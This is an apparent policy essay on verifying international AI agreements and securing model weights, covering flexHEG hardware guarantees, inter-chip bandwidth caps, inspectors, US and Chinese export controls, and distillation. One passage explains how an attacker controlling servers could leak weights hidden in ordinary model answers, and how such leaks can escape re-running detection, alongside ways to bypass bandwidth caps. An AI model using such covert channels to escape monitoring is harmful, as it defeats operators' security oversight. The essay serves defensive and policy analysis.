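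Knowing which program a chip ran is not always enough, because the same general training program can train a model for a shop or for an air force, depending on the data. An inspector would also need the chip to sign for the data, and a way to examine that data without seeing a company's secrets. The method also depends on trusting the chip. Baker and colleagues note that one side may not trust some suppliers, and warn that states might have to replace chips with weak security. Allies already run American chips, so they have less reason than China to object, though they may not want an American company to be the only judge of what the signatures prove.

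Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a separate guard to each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, describes the guard as a small processor that sits with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor checks what the chip is doing against agreed rules, and anyone can audit its design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses an "interlock" version, in which the guard controls the data passing in and out of the chip, and a way to adapt the network card to do this.

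A flexHEG could verify much more than a log can, and it could stop forbidden work as it began. The ability to stop work makes it close to the kill switch that foreign customers fear. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so a Japanese data centre's chips might stop only if the Japanese and US governments both agreed. The proposal is still a design, and its strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

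### Limits on links between chips

Training a large model requires fast connections between many chips, but running a finished one does not. A host could therefore cap the speed of the connections between small groups of chips and offer the cap as evidence that nobody is training a leading model there.

Suppose the cap is 10 gigabits a second and the groups exchange one byte for each of a model's trillion parameters after every training step. Each exchange would take about 13 minutes, so a run of a million steps would need about 25 years for communication alone.

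Developers can get round a bandwidth cap by exchanging results less often. Researchers have trained smaller models with exchanges only about every 500 steps, which would cut the 25 years to about 19 days. Compressing the data would cut it further. These methods may lose some quality at large scale, so a cap makes training harder without ruling it out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say that bandwidth limits depend on how models are built now. They expect partial re-running and inspectors with access to code to stay useful after that changes.

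A cap is one of the easiest methods to introduce because it needs no new chips and inspectors can check the cabling during a visit. It suits a data centre that only serves models, but a university in Munich that trains its own would have to accept a heavy restriction in return for an exemption.

### Inspectors and staff

Human inspection is the most familiar method. An inspector with access to the code could settle most questions about a job in a few hours, and could also examine contracts and payments, which none of the technical methods can do. A signature from a chip identifies a program, and a re-run confirms a result, but neither shows whether a customer's parent company is in Shenzhen. Because the American rule depends on where the parent is, checking ownership will require documents and people however good the hardware becomes.

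The drawback is that inspectors could learn too much, and Scher and Thiergart note that wider access creates privacy and security problems. A cloud company in Frankfurt, for example, could hardly let American officials read its German customers' programs. As in Euratom, the partner's own inspectors could see the code while outsiders repeated a sample of their checks. Here, the repeat checks would take place in a facility that both sides control. Baker and colleagues list the lack of such shared computing clusters as one of the gaps to fill. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out sovereignty and commercial objections, which may matter more among partners than the technology does.

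Employees can also reveal violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work ready to use now. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so they should work better for large contracts than for small ones.

### Why nobody can count weights

Inspectors can detect stolen uranium by checking stocks against their records, and could do the same for chips. This method doesn't detect stolen model weights, because copying them leaves the original file in place. The owner may learn of the theft when a rival releases a suspiciously similar model, or may never learn of it.

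Protection therefore has to concentrate on the way out. The trillion-parameter model that fits on one hard drive is 8 trillion bits long. The time to send it is

*time = size in bits ÷ bits per second*

Copying one terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-a-second link, a common speed for a single server. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days. The limit gives the owner time to notice a theft in progress but does not prevent the theft.

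*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defence against the most capable attackers, builds on this idea. It would keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy one building and run only authorised software. Data above the outbound limit would have to leave on encrypted physical media. Direct network connections between enclaves would be barred, which, according to the standard, causes trouble for training spread over several sites.

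A busy public service needs more than 1 megabit a second to send its answers. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the site with 50 billion tokens a day sends 200 gigabytes of plain text daily, so five days of answers contain as much data as the model's terabyte of weights. An attacker who controlled the servers could hide the weights in ordinary answers by steering the choice between equally plausible words.

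Re-running the answers can expose this trick. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that, in tests on four models, this check quickly detected attackers who did not know the random seed behind the model's choices. Some who knew the seed hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token and went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the example site would take almost 15 years to leak the terabyte, and a longer test might well catch the attacker first. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens to leak at that rate, so a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could get the key from a few long answers.

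Future hardware modules, which data centres cannot yet buy, may let weights run only on approved machines, so that a stolen file would be useless elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on these modules and suggests that they could support international verification, because others could check a government's commitments about who runs a model.

### American controls on weights

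The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American rule to control model weights. It created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 31 million H100-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. At that efficiency, reaching the threshold would take about 82 million H100-hours, or 34 days on 100,000 H100s.

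Exporters would have needed authorisation to send these weights to most countries. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS also claimed authority over certain weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A foreign developer with no American weights or staff could therefore have come under the rule.

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which let chips go to the 18 partner countries, also covered these weights and applied the same parent-company test, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce issues interim final rule*. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could also send their own weights to other places not under an arms embargo. An American developer could therefore have stored a model in a Brazilian data centre, subject to the security conditions that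 Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes for riskier destinations. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with three paragraphs of the security requirements.

BIS excluded from its controls open weights, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open one. A developer could therefore legally publish its weights to the whole world but might need a licence to send them privately to one firm in Kuala Lumpur. This was probably unavoidable, since nobody can recall a published file. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare open models with strong encryption, which the United States tried to keep from foreign buyers in the 1990s. Academic papers and free software spread it anyway, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly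 distinguishes weights from hardware, for which it judges export controls reasonably effective because officials can trace the goods. It warns that closing off open models would push users towards less visible suppliers.

BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091, its control on model weights, and removed it in a November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster notes. The new rule instead limits Chinese companies' access to computing power for training, and puts no equivalent control on a finished model's weights.

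BIS can still act against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the American AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person used its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic had cut off all customers. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, and the order also covered its own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter two weeks later exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

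The order gave trusted status to selected organisations, whereas the Diffusion Rule had given it to countries. It also treated using a model through an interface as an export, even though no weights were transferred. Mayer Brown calls this novel because BIS had long taken the opposite view of cloud software. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### China's draft of October 2026

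On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that exporters could face restrictions on models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size, although the draft named no models. The government would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

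The restrictions would cover deploying a listed model on servers abroad. Access through an interface, website or app would stay unrestricted, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A bank in Jakarta could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need permission before the bank could run it on its own machines. This would keep the weights in China while developers continue to sell access abroad.

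The draft also treats publication differently from the Diffusion Rule. Technology that is already public is outside its scope, but new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Chinese companies that run their own data centres overseas would also get simplified licensing. The published accounts mention no list of friendly countries, so China's easier terms depend on who owns the servers, much as US terms do for American-owned data centres in Malaysia. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters must register some transfers until the final rules appear.

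### What an exemption for weights would need

If partners could hold advanced weights without a licence, every host would need to meet the same security standard. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides a scale of security levels that governments could write into an agreement.

| Security level | Attackers that the host should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled hackers who take easy opportunities |
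| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

One weak host matters more for weights than for chips, because a single stolen copy of the weights exposes the whole model, while a theft of chips is limited to the chips that host holds. If ten partners each have a 2% chance of losing their copy in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 18%. If one of the ten is lax and has a 20% chance, that figure rises to 33%.

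China's intelligence services are the obvious threat, so partners that hold weights would probably need SL4 or SL5 security. Scher and Thiergart think that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years. Until then, a government could let partners hold models whose theft would do limited harm, and give them access to the best ones through an interface run from a few well-guarded sites.

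Partners have good reason to dislike that arrangement. After the June order, the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Keeping fewer copies of the weights improves security but leaves partners less independent. A treaty guaranteeing continued access would reduce this conflict but not settle it.

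Hosts would also have to log each time a person or program read the weights, and how much data left afterwards. They would need to protect the logs from changes by their own administrators, perhaps by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry to the partner government as it is made. Logs can expose a careless insider or a large transfer, but an intruder who had taken over the logging system could still hide their activity.

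Each new copy of the weights should be reported to a register that names the host, the site and the ultimate parent company. If large transfers had to travel on encrypted disks, as the SL5 standard requires, each new copy would involve a shipment that both the sender and the recipient could report. But the register would cover only declared copies. When a host left the scheme, officials could order it to delete its copy but could not confirm that it had kept no backup. Withdrawing the decryption keys would be more reliable, provided that hardware had prevented the host from obtaining them.

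Subsidiaries need rules for both ownership and staff. Mondaq's *BIS announces worldwide export controls on advanced chips and AI models* reports that BIS warned about an American cloud company training an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign group and handing over the weights. A parent-company test on exports would not stop this, because the weights have not left the country, yet the subsidiary can send them to its parent in minutes. A sale of the host company creates the same risk, so the exemption should end automatically when the parent changes. Foreign employees also need a clear rule in advance, since the Commerce Department had to write one for Anthropic's trusted partners during a shutdown.

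### Distillation and the companies' own rules

A developer in a target country can gain a stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It can use distillation, which means asking the model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Rules on who holds the weights cannot catch this, because the developer needs only the answers that the provider sells.

AI companies try to prevent leakage by choosing their customers. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by groups from places it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. This is the same kind of ownership test, so it also misses a customer that is 49% Chinese-owned, and private firms have less power than BIS to find out who owns whom.

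In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, the answers would total about a third of one day's output from the example site, so they would not have triggered a bandwidth limit. The exchange and account counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accused.

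How much distillation transfers is uncertain. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, on 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 tasks on average. This suggests that any copying had not closed the gap in hacking skills. However, the testers had switched off safeguards that would normally keep the closed models from giving customers such answers, so the result is weak evidence about other skills. Distillation probably works better for ordinary programming and reasoning, where the stronger model answers freely.

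Export law could cover distillation only by treating a model's answers, or access to the model, as exports. The June 2026 letter treated access as an export, and as an immediate result allied customers lost the service too. Identity checks like those BIS proposed in 2024 for cloud providers and their resellers would burden partners much less, and would make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to open accounts under false names.
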